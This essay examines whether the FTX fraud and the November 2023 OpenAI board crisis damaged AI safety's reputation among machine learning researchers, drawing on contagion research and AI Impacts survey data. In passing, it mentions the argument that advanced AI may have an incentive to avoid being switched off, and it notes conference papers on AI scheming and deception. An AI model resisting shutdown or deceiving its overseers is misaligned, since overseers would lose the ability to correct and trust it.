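# How the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis affected AI safety's standing with machine learning researchers

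## The two events and AI safety's ties to effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. EA took up AI safety early, funded much of the early work and supplied many of the people who did it, so for some years outsiders had trouble telling the two apart.

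Two events then damaged the effective altruism movement. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, a famous effective altruist and one of the movement's richest backers, turned out to have taken billions of dollars from customers. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Many observers blamed effective altruists on the board. Nobody appears to have directly measured whether these events also lowered AI safety's standing with machine learning (ML) researchers, the people who publish or work on machine learning in universities or companies. Most of them do not work on AI safety, but the field needs them as recruits, co-authors and signatories.

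### How the movement came to fund and staff the field

The worry about runaway AI is older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system more capable than humans at any cognitive task. From 2005 the institute turned to the danger that such a system might pose, as Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. At Oxford the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought ideas from both groups to a wide readership. A community of self-described rationalists grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and a shared blog, LessWrong. Campos and Schiff also record a long-standing complaint that only a minority of the two institutes' members had a background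 in technical AI research. So ML researchers already had a reason to discount AI safety before FTX collapsed.

A group of Oxford academics coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011. They drew on utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks actions by how much they add to overall welfare, and compared causes by how much good a given sum of money or a given career could do in each. Many effective altruists later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that because far more people may live in the future than are alive today, even a small reduction in an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) could outweigh a large benefit to people now living. Anyone who accepts this argument and thinks advanced AI might cause human extinction has a reason to rank AI among the most important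 causes. Many effective altruists work on other causes, though. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott's study of the movement's practice compared AI safety with two of its other areas, neglected tropical diseases and cultured meat.

The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. One of its leaders, Holden Karnofsky, announced in 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority that year. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* justified the choice by the movement's usual three tests of how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. The largest grant at that point was $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, a senior figure in mainstream AI, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley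 Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy later gave at least $30 million in early support to OpenAI and $55 million to create Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*.

The effective altruism movement also built the route by which people entered AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an invented but typical case. A computer science undergraduate joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The paper then describes career advising, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as parts of one self-sustaining community. Insiders use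 the term "field-building" for deliberate work to bring more people and institutions into a research field. Much of this work happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and shed academia's baggage, "and, perhaps, some of its strengths". In 2022, an ML professor could easily have known AI safety only as something effective altruists did online.

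### AI safety, AI ethics and ordinary machine learning

AI ethics is research on the present harms of AI, such as bias and surveillance. It grew out of studies of systems already in use, and its practitioners tend to trace harm to the society and institutions around a system, while AI safety researchers more often look for a badly specified objective inside it. Leading figures in AI ethics have often criticised AI safety, in a dispute that predates FTX. Their best-known criticism is that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

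Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, classifying researchers by the keywords in their papers. Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one group. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups. Because the figures pool all six years, they cannot show whether either event widened the gap. They do suggest that AI researchers who care about harm were never a single group with one opinion of effective altruism.

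AI safety and AI ethics are both small beside the rest of machine learning. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety and ethics together made up 9.2% of them. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it passed ethics for the first time (1,282 papers against 1,213). Nearly three quarters of the safety papers concern interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) or training models to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182, by Silva's count, deal with scheming and deception, control, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk. The AI safety work that ML researchers see at conferences is therefore mostly technical work on language models. They are more likely to encounter the argument about extinction through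 the news and open letters, which is also how they learned about FTX and the OpenAI board.

The meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. On a simple reading, it covers any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, including AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that reading appealing but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Survey respondents who approve of "AI safety" may therefore be approving of different things, from fairness audits to warnings about superintelligence.

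### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried made effective altruism part of his public image. He once described it as a way to "get filthy rich, for charity's sake", a line that Gizmodo repeated when FTX collapsed. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which funded longtermist causes, including AI safety, and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Its grant recipients included academic researchers.

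FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic, a company that former OpenAI researchers had started in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was too careless about safety. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives Anthropic's valuation at the time of the investment as $3.4 billion. The stake was about 8% in March 2024, when the bankrupt estate filed to sell most of it for $884 million, a sale covered in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. For more than a year after the collapse, then, the estate of a company notorious for fraud was among the larger shareholders of one of the laboratories most closely identified with AI safety. Anthropic had only accepted an investment, so any damage to its reputation would be a clear case of reputational contagion, in which people lose standing because they are linked to wrongdoers, even though they took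 no part in the wrong.

In November 2022 the trade outlet CoinDesk published a balance sheet from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which seemed to depend heavily on a token that FTX itself had created. Within days, reports emerged that FTX had been passing customers' deposits to Alameda to cover bad trades and lavish spending (Fortune, 2024). The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their open letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues, including Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind their grants. They condemned any deception by its leaders and warned grantees that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments.

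Replies to that letter cast doubt on the idea that the movement was merely unlucky in its donor. Former Alameda employees wrote that a group of staff quit in 2018 over poor financial controls and Bankman-Fried's conduct. One had been told that people in EA leadership roles heard about it. Another commenter had asked leaders about the split in 2021 and was told only that it had been hard. A third had heard many private warnings about Bankman-Fried's honesty but added that nobody expected fraud on this scale. These are recollections written during a difficult week, and they conflict. Still, to the extent that leaders ignored warnings, the movement's loss of reputation reflected its own judgement, though not the judgement of a doctoral student working on interpretability who had never met those leaders.

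Bahamian authorities arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022 and sent him to the United States. On 2 November 2023 a jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and on 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He had told customers that their deposits were safe while directing colleagues to alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw almost without limit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, as Neumeister (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week.

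### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in November 2023 a non-profit board still controlled the company. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the Georgetown policy institute.

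Two of the six board members had clear ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, had moved to an institute that Open Philanthropy had paid to set up, and held the seat that Karnofsky had given up to avoid a conflict of interest. McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that incubates EA organisations and that received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Understanding AI, which described these connections during the crisis, reported none for Sutskever or D'Angelo. All four voted against Altman. Effective altruists were half of the majority, and if either had not supported the motion, it would have had only three votes out of six, one short of a majority.

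The crisis ran as follows.

- Friday 17 November 2023: the board announced Altman's departure, on the ground that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI (2023) named its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and took the chairmanship from Brockman, who then quit.
- Sunday 19 November: talks about Altman's return failed, and the board appointed a second interim chief, Emmett Shear, formerly of the streaming service Twitch.
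- Monday 20 November: Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, offered Altman and Brockman a new research division, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Sutskever publicly regretted his vote.
- Tuesday 21 November: OpenAI agreed to take both men back.
- Wednesday 29 November: Altman formally resumed his post. OpenAI named a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were out.

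The board never explained its decision in any detail that week, so others offered their own explanations. Goudarzi (2023), in *A tale of two camps*, repeated an interpretation from *The Atlantic* that the firing was the climax of a struggle between Silicon Valley optimists and people who feared that AI could destroy humanity. The writer at Understanding AI assumed that the four had thought they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. This was a reasonable guess from their biographies, and anyone forming an opinion in November 2023 had to rely on it. A law firm's review for OpenAI later attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety.

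The timing made things worse, because the board acted fifteen days after Bankman-Fried's conviction, when newspapers had just been covering effective altruism again as the creed of a convicted fraudster. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written the Monday after the board acted, said that the movement's reputation had "cratered" with FTX and that the board had now left AI safety people looking like "laughingstocks". This is one technology journalist's impression, from someone fairly sympathetic to the board's concerns, and it isn't based on a poll of researchers. But it fairly describes what many people in AI safety feared.

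### Movement, cause and what can be measured

One of Platformer's two remarks is about effective altruism and the other is about AI safety, and the movement can lose standing without the cause losing it too. A researcher may think effective altruists are arrogant, or worse, and still believe that advanced AI needs much more safety work. Another may admire the movement's work on malaria and find the talk of rogue AI silly. Dislike of one could certainly spread to the other, because they shared donors, staff and vocabulary, but this has to be shown, and a poll in which people say they dislike effective altruism does not show it.

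People inside effective altruism have themselves been separating it from AI safety. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves simply people working on AI safety. The essay attributes this to their belief that the movement has served its purpose and that a niche ideology gets in the way of building large organisations and political alliances, though some may be distancing themselves from a damaged name.

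If AI safety's standing among ML researchers fell, the effects should show up in recruiting, collaboration and public association. Fewer students and researchers, or fewer of the good ones, would apply to safety programmes or take safety jobs. Researchers outside the field would turn down its grants, avoid co-authorship, or refuse partnerships with its organisations. They would also decline to sign its statements or take care to say that they have nothing to do with it. Any of these could change without the others. A professor might accept a safety grant and keep quiet about it, or sign an open letter about extinction while advising students to work on something else.

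All three are also easy to misread, because other things happened at the same time. The Future Fund's grants ended when it collapsed, and a project that closed for lack of money is not evidence of anyone's opinion of AI safety. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the public and much of the profession began to take AI's risks more seriously for reasons unconnected with Bankman-Fried. The board crisis came so soon after the verdict that it is hard to separate their effects in a survey from 2024. In Silva's counts, safety's share of conference papers went from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024, its sharpest rise, just after both scandals. The field was plainly not collapsing, but the counts cannot show whether it would have grown faster, or drawn in different people, without the scandals.

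## Research on how scandals spread to people who were not involved

Four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Jeremy Kahn (2022), the AI editor of Fortune, wrote in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that if effective altruism fell into disrepute, there could be much less money for AI safety, and "disillusionment with EA could dissuade talented students from entering the field". It is less obvious why students would be put off, because a cryptocurrency fraud is no evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Sociologists and economists have studied how scandals hurt people who took no part in them. Their results make Kahn's forecast plausible, though the harm they find to bystanders is usually modest.

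### Four ways a scandal can spread

In the crudest case, an observer puts the wrongdoer and the bystander in one group and thinks worse of everyone in it. Hussinger and Pellens, in *Guilt by association*, use the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of stigma, a deeply discrediting attribute that keeps a person from full social acceptance. People tend to assume that associates chose one another, so stigma can pass along a tie that formed before anyone knew of the wrong. A researcher who took a Future Fund grant in the spring of 2022 would have such a tie. Even a very slight tie can be enough. In one experiment that Hussinger and Pellens mention, interviewers expected less of job candidates who sat next to an obese woman. During the OpenAI crisis, Fortune (2023) gave readers a basis for this kind of grouping by linking Altman's and Bankman-Fried's companies through effective altruism, although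 it called the two men "wildly different."

Other observers infer that the whole group shares the flaw, which can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before November 2022 an ML researcher thought there was a 10% chance that the movement tolerated dishonesty in a good cause, and that she thinks a fraud like FTX's is five times as likely if it did. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, she should raise her estimate to about 36%. If she thinks the fraud was equally likely either way, her estimate should stay at 10%. People were having roughly this argument in the week FTX fell. Kahn reported that some wondered whether Bankman-Fried had used the movement's utilitarian reasoning to excuse what he did. MacAskill replied that anyone who committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, and cited old passages warning against doing harm now for the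 sake of later good. Kahn noted that those passages relied partly on the utilitarian argument that bad publicity would hurt the larger cause, so they can't have reassured anyone who already suspected the flaw.

An observer may also doubt the group's judgement without thinking anyone in it was dishonest. Effective altruists presented themselves as unusually good at weighing evidence and at taking unlikely disasters seriously, but many of them missed a disaster at one of their own biggest donors. A sceptical professor might well ask why she should trust the same people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. This doubt should matter more for forecasts about systems that do not exist yet, where she has to rely on the forecaster, than for interpretability results, which she can check herself.

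Finally, fear of what third parties will think can lead people to avoid an association even when nobody's own opinion has changed. For example, an organiser might ask twenty professors to sign a statement about AI risk. None of them minds effective altruism, but each suspects that some of the others do, so all twenty decline. Their refusals then seem to confirm that the cause is disreputable. An anonymous poll of the professors' own opinions would not detect this effect.

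### How retractions affect neighbouring research

Some of the best evidence comes from scientific fraud, where economists can compare citations before and after a scandal. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang announced in *Science* that his team had isolated stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Within a year the journal had retracted the paper, and investigators later found fraud. South Korea curtailed stem cell funding for five years, and some researchers elsewhere left the field. In 2007 a Harvard team showed that some of Hwang's lesser claims contained useful insights, so the researchers who left had abandoned some good science.

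In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) tested whether a retraction harms related work by other scientists. They took 1,104 biomedical papers that journals had retracted by 2009 and used the PubMed database's keyword matching to find other papers on the same narrow topics, keeping only those that had appeared before the retraction and shared no author with the retracted paper. The controls were the papers printed immediately before and after each related paper in the same journal issue. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend before the retractions. Afterwards, the related papers lost 5.7% of their yearly citations relative to the controls. The retracted papers themselves lost 69%. The related papers' loss grew over the following years, with no sign of recovery. The affected topics also drew fewer new papers and less money from the US National Institutes of Health,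 and funding fell more than the number of papers.

Scientists might have had a good reason to leave, since a retraction can show that a line of research was unsound. Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs that they were also protecting their reputations. Among retractions that left a paper's results worthless, those caused by deliberate deception reduced citations to related papers by 7.8% on average, while those caused by honest mistakes had no such effect. The team also compared citing scientists in universities with those in companies, assuming that academics depend more on their peers' good opinion. Both groups cut their citations to the retracted papers equally, but academics also cut their citations to the related papers, which company scientists went on citing almost as before.

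I find the comparison with companies the more persuasive of these two tests, though it is still indirect. Fraud might also give people a rational reason to suspect more undiscovered fraud nearby, but that reason should apply to company scientists too.

 The data, as Azoulay and colleagues concede, cannot directly separate fear for one's reputation from learning that a field is weak.

FTX differs from all of these cases because the fraud had nothing to do with research. It did not invalidate any alignment results, so scientists lacked the best reason to back away, but they might still have done so. Rion (2025), in *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct*, describes a study by Rainer Widmann, Michael Rose and Marina Chugunova of 210 scientists at US universities who faced public allegations of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. Other researchers cited the accused scientists'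 earlier work less once the allegations surfaced, although the allegations had no bearing on its quality. The closest colleagues in the co-author network cut their citations most, according to 190researchblog's *The Scientific Community Sanctions Sexual Misconduct*. They may have heard more about the case or had the most to lose from the connection.

### What happens to former associates

Hussinger and Pellens studied scientists who had once worked with a researcher guilty of misconduct but had no part in the fraud. They used cases that the US Office of Research Integrity investigated between 1993 and 2008. After the scandal, other scientists cited these former collaborators 8–9% less than a control group. In Retraction Watch's *Work with someone who later commits misconduct?* (2017), Hussinger and Pellens explained that the controls were collaborators of equally eminent but honest researchers,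 and that the result is causal only if their model's assumptions hold. The office publishes the names of the guilty, so anyone could have looked up who was innocent, but this did not fully protect the former collaborators. Hussinger and Pellens also cite earlier research in business, where a scandal at one firm can hurt its whole industry and executives with ties to a firm's wrongdoing may lose pay.

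The penalty was larger in 1950s Hollywood. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao found that artists who were never on the anti-communist blacklist had a 13% lower chance of finding work if they had worked with someone who was, even when the collaboration came before the list existed, according to Stanford GSB (2010). The drop was 20% for actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer. Even a producer who did not believe such an actor was a communist could avoid hiring them for fear that somebody else might believe it.

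### Who escapes, and who gains

Scandals do much less harm to people further removed from them. In the retraction data, most of the damage to related papers fell on the most closely related ones, and the average related paper lost only about a tenth as many citations as the retracted one. FTX is several steps from a typical safety researcher, since the connection runs from Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, then to AI safety, and then to one person's work. Proven usefulness also seems to limit the harm. Academics barely penalised related papers that a patent had cited, though fewer than one in ten had been cited this way.

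Eminence can protect people from the effects of a scandal they were not involved in. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* summarises a study of co-authors on retracted papers in which the most eminent tenth lost essentially no citations to their other work, while the rest lost significantly. Fame alone is less reliable protection. Hollywood artists who had appeared in a top-ten film suffered more than those in less successful films (16% against 10%), and even Oscar winners lost 9%.

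A scandal can also move people towards related work or groups. Papers that a retracted article had cited gained 6.1% in citations, apparently because researchers who stayed in the field returned to its sounder earlier work. A review, *Organizational Wrongdoing as the “Foundational” Grand Challenge*, describes a similar pattern after the Catholic Church's sex scandals, when some members left religion altogether and others joined more extreme congregations. Someone who gave up on effective altruism in 2022 could likewise have given up on AI safety or continued with it under another name.

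### What contagion predicts for AI safety

If the two scandals did spread to AI safety, these studies suggest where to look.

- Standing should drop soon after November 2022 or November 2023. A slow decline that began years earlier would point to something else.
- People and projects with visible ties to effective altruism should lose most, and technical work that an outsider can check should lose least.
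- University researchers should be warier than company researchers, and students warier than famous professors, who can afford an awkward association.
- If fear of third parties is the main mechanism, public acts such as signing a statement should suffer more than opinions given in confidence.

The two events should also have harmed AI safety's standing in different ways. FTX involved deliberate fraud, the kind of wrongdoing that did the most damage in the retraction data, but it had little to do with AI. OpenAI's directors, who were not convicted of anything, showed poor judgement in running an AI company, a subject AI safety advocates claim to understand. The board crisis should therefore have done harm mainly by making people doubt that claim.

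Contagion could have reduced safety research without causing a collapse in the number of papers. For illustration, a cut of one tenth in 2024, about the size of the penalty for former collaborators, would have lowered safety's share of the conference papers that Silva counted from roughly 4.4% to the actual 4.0%. That gap would be too small to see in a series that had more than doubled in a year.

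### Rival explanations

Any low standing AI safety had after 2022 could predate FTX's collapse, since the field's dispute with AI ethics is older. Kahn called the split "increasingly entrenched and bitter" and described it as mixed up with race and gender, since most prominent safety researchers were white men. Critics who already had these objections may have used FTX as a new argument without lowering their opinion of the field.

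Lost funding could also explain a decline in ML researchers' interest in AI safety. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, an article in the machine learning newsletter The Batch, reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. That figure probably includes the $500 million investment in Anthropic, in which case the other recipients shared only about $30 million. The Future Fund's pledges included prizes at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, for work such as detecting dangerous behaviour in neural networks. If such prizes disappeared, fewer ML researchers would come across AI safety in a friendly setting, and their interest could fade without any disapproval. Reputational damage would be harder to repair than lost funding, which a new donor could replace.

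Some researchers reject AI safety because they disagree with its claims. A researcher who thought human extinction from AI was a fantasy had reason to dislike the OpenAI board's supposed motives even if she had never heard of effective altruism. The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* treated the crisis as a symptom of a wider division. If that is right, researchers' opinions of safety advocates should depend mainly on their opinions about the risk, and knowing about the advocates' ties to effective altruism should make little difference.

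The release of ChatGPT is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. It came so soon after FTX collapsed that almost any before-and-after comparison of yearly data, such as survey answers or application numbers, spans both events. ChatGPT could have hidden real damage by making AI risk seem urgent and bringing in newcomers with no opinion of effective altruism. It could also have created a false appearance of damage by exposing many more ML researchers to predictions of doom that they found silly. A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish between these possibilities. It would be more informative to compare, over the same months, researchers who knew of the field's ties to effective altruism with researchers who did not, since ChatGPT reached both groups.

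## Surveys of and interviews with machine learning researchers

Nobody appears to have compared machine learning researchers' views of AI safety before and after the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis. However, several teams have asked these researchers about AI risk and safety research at different times. The earliest interviews took place in early 2022, before FTX collapsed, and the latest surveys in mid-2024 or later, after the OpenAI board crisis.

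### Opinion before FTX collapsed

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who was looking for ways to interest ML researchers in AI safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend.

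Gates presented the interviewees with the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers wanted, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The interviewees were split on both. They usually objected on technical grounds, saying that engineers would test systems before releasing them, that ordinary progress would solve the alignment problem, or that nobody would design an objective that badly.

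Of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment, only 13 were potentially interested. The true share was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments. Those who weren't interested had different priorities or skills, or wanted to see the problem in current systems first. Low interest after 2022 is therefore evidence of damage only if it is lower than this. When Gates followed up five or six months later, still before FTX fell, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said they had done something new at work because of it. People may exaggerate such effects to an interviewer they liked, but these researchers don't seem to have dismissed AI safety's advocates.

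In a small pilot study, Gates also had 28 authors from leading conferences rate eight introductions to AI safety. They liked a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, an ML professor, best. They gave the lowest ratings to an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both then at Open Philanthropy and both popular among effective altruists. Participants complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and several wanted to hear from AI researchers instead. It's hard to tell whether they disliked what Cotra and Carlsmith said or who they were, because the two were also among the most direct about human extinction. The results came out in late December 2022, so participants may have done some of the reading after FTX collapsed, but none of their recurring complaints concerned the fraud.

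### Support for safety research from 2016 to 2023

The best evidence on change over time comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who publish at top AI conferences. It has repeatedly asked them whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority than it does now, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of three waves.

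| Fieldwork | Timing | Answers to this question | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Six years before FTX collapsed | 167 | 49% |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Three months before FTX collapsed | 263 | 68% |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | Eleven months after FTX, weeks before the board crisis | 1,329 | 70% |

In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the previous year, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023, it added four more publication venues and offered $50 for taking part. Its invitations reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so far fewer answered this one. AI Impacts' first announcement gave the 2022 result as 69%.

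The 2023 wave closed nine days before the jury convicted Bankman-Fried and 24 days before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, so its responses could reflect the FTX collapse but not the board crisis.

AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than at making systems more capable. The examples in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) range from making algorithms easier to interpret to "long-term existential risks" and policy research. Half of the 2023 respondents also saw an example about bias, which made no difference to their answers. Respondents could therefore answer "much more" without being worried about extinction.

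Most of the rise came before FTX collapsed. Support grew by 19 points in the six years to 2022, or about three points a year. It grew by two more points by October 2023, whereas the earlier pace would have added roughly four. Growth seems to have slowed, but the samples are too small to establish that.

### What a two-point rise can rule out

Readers can calculate the uncertainty from the published numbers. If a share p of n respondents give some answer, the standard error of that share is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error measures how far the share is likely to be off by chance.

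- For 2022, √(0.68 × 0.32 / 263) is 0.0288, or 2.88 percentage points.
- For 2023, √(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,329) is 0.0126, or 1.26 points.
- For the difference between the years, √(2.88² + 1.26²) is 3.14 points.

Multiplying the last figure by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about six points, so the true change could be between a fall of four points and a rise of eight. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 263 respondents in 2022, which no later survey can change.

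Even a bigger sample could not have separated the effect of the FTX scandal from that of ChatGPT, which came out between the two waves. If, hypothetically, the scandal had cut support for safety research by eight points while ChatGPT and the public argument about AI raised it by ten, AI Impacts would have recorded a rise of two points, the same as if neither had mattered much. A steeper rise would have been just as ambiguous, since support might have risen even more without the scandal.

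The ChatGPT effect may well have been large. Between the two waves, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. That change might be expected to make respondents want much more safety research, so it is slightly odd that support barely moved. One possible reason is that respondents had to say whether safety research should get more or less priority than it currently did. AI safety got far more attention in 2023 than in 2022, so someone who answered "more" both times was asking for a higher level the second time. That would be evidence against a loss of standing.

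The share of respondents who put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The samples for this question were larger, and the margin of error on the change is about 4.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who believes that FTX hurt AI safety could reasonably cite it as evidence.

The fall from 48% isn't strong evidence, though. The median answer was 5% in both years. Only 559 of the 738 participants in 2022 answered this question, against 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If unworried people were more likely to give up partway through the 2022 survey, the 48% was too high. The wider choice of conferences probably did not cause the fall, because Grace and colleagues found very similar opinions among the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML.

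AI Impacts also asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. This question comes closest to measuring what respondents think of the people who worry. The share answering "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" was 59% in 2022 and 55% in 2023, whereas it should have risen if FTX had made AI safety's advocates look foolish. However, respondents may have been thinking of the general public rather than effective altruists or safety researchers.

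### Who chose not to answer

About five in six of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and their opinions may have differed from those of the people who did. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a hypothetical case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones. In that case, the share who saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad would be about 20%, rather than the roughly 40% the survey suggested.

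A constant bias of this kind would do little harm to a comparison between years, but the comparison would fail if the FTX scandal changed who was willing to respond. For example, if real support for more safety research fell to 60% after the scandal, and people who did not want more of it became only two thirds as likely to respond as people who did, AI Impacts would have recorded 69% support and missed the drop.

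There are reasons to doubt that this happened. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace points out that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else, so it is unlikely that enthusiasts produced the headline figure. This evidence does less to rule out the possibility that a hostile minority recognised the senders and deleted the email.

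Grace also reports something close to a direct test, from the summer before FTX collapsed, of whether association with AI safety organisations affected researchers' willingness to respond. In 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations under various combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts itself, and some with none. The combinations of logos all drew response rates of 8–9% before reminders. This was not a careful experiment, because Grace was trying to raise the response rate and changed other things too. Still, a link to the organisations best known for warning about superintelligence did not seem to put ML researchers off. Repeating the comparison a year later could have been very informative, but AI Impacts has not reported doing so. The overall response rate fell from 17% to 15% over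 that year, though larger mailing lists usually get lower rates.

By early 2024, after both events, some researchers were openly suspicious of the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some had suggested effective altruism influenced how the questions were framed, because AI Impacts had funding from effective altruist donors. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the survey, and the published paper thanks Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and MacAskill, three of the five people who signed the Future Fund's resignation letter. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, told the magazine that "EA's reputation is deteriorating, and backlash is coming". Grace replied that she could probably "denounce EA or something", and noted that she had written at length about the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct.

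A tie to effective altruism had thus become a reason for at least some people to distrust work on AI risk. But the ML researchers the magazine quoted by name gave other reasons. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part because many of them, "as in previous years", assumed the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because he thought vague talk of extinction drew attention away from more urgent problems. Neither man mentioned FTX or the OpenAI board. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, had ignored the invitation because she doesn't generally answer strangers who email asking her to do more work.

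### Surveys after the board crisis

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, which could be the most useful because it asked almost the same questions as earlier waves, but after both events. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them. She also wrote that people who declined the 2024 survey could say why. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them declined partly to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as long-term risks crowding out "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers are too few to support any conclusion about the rest.

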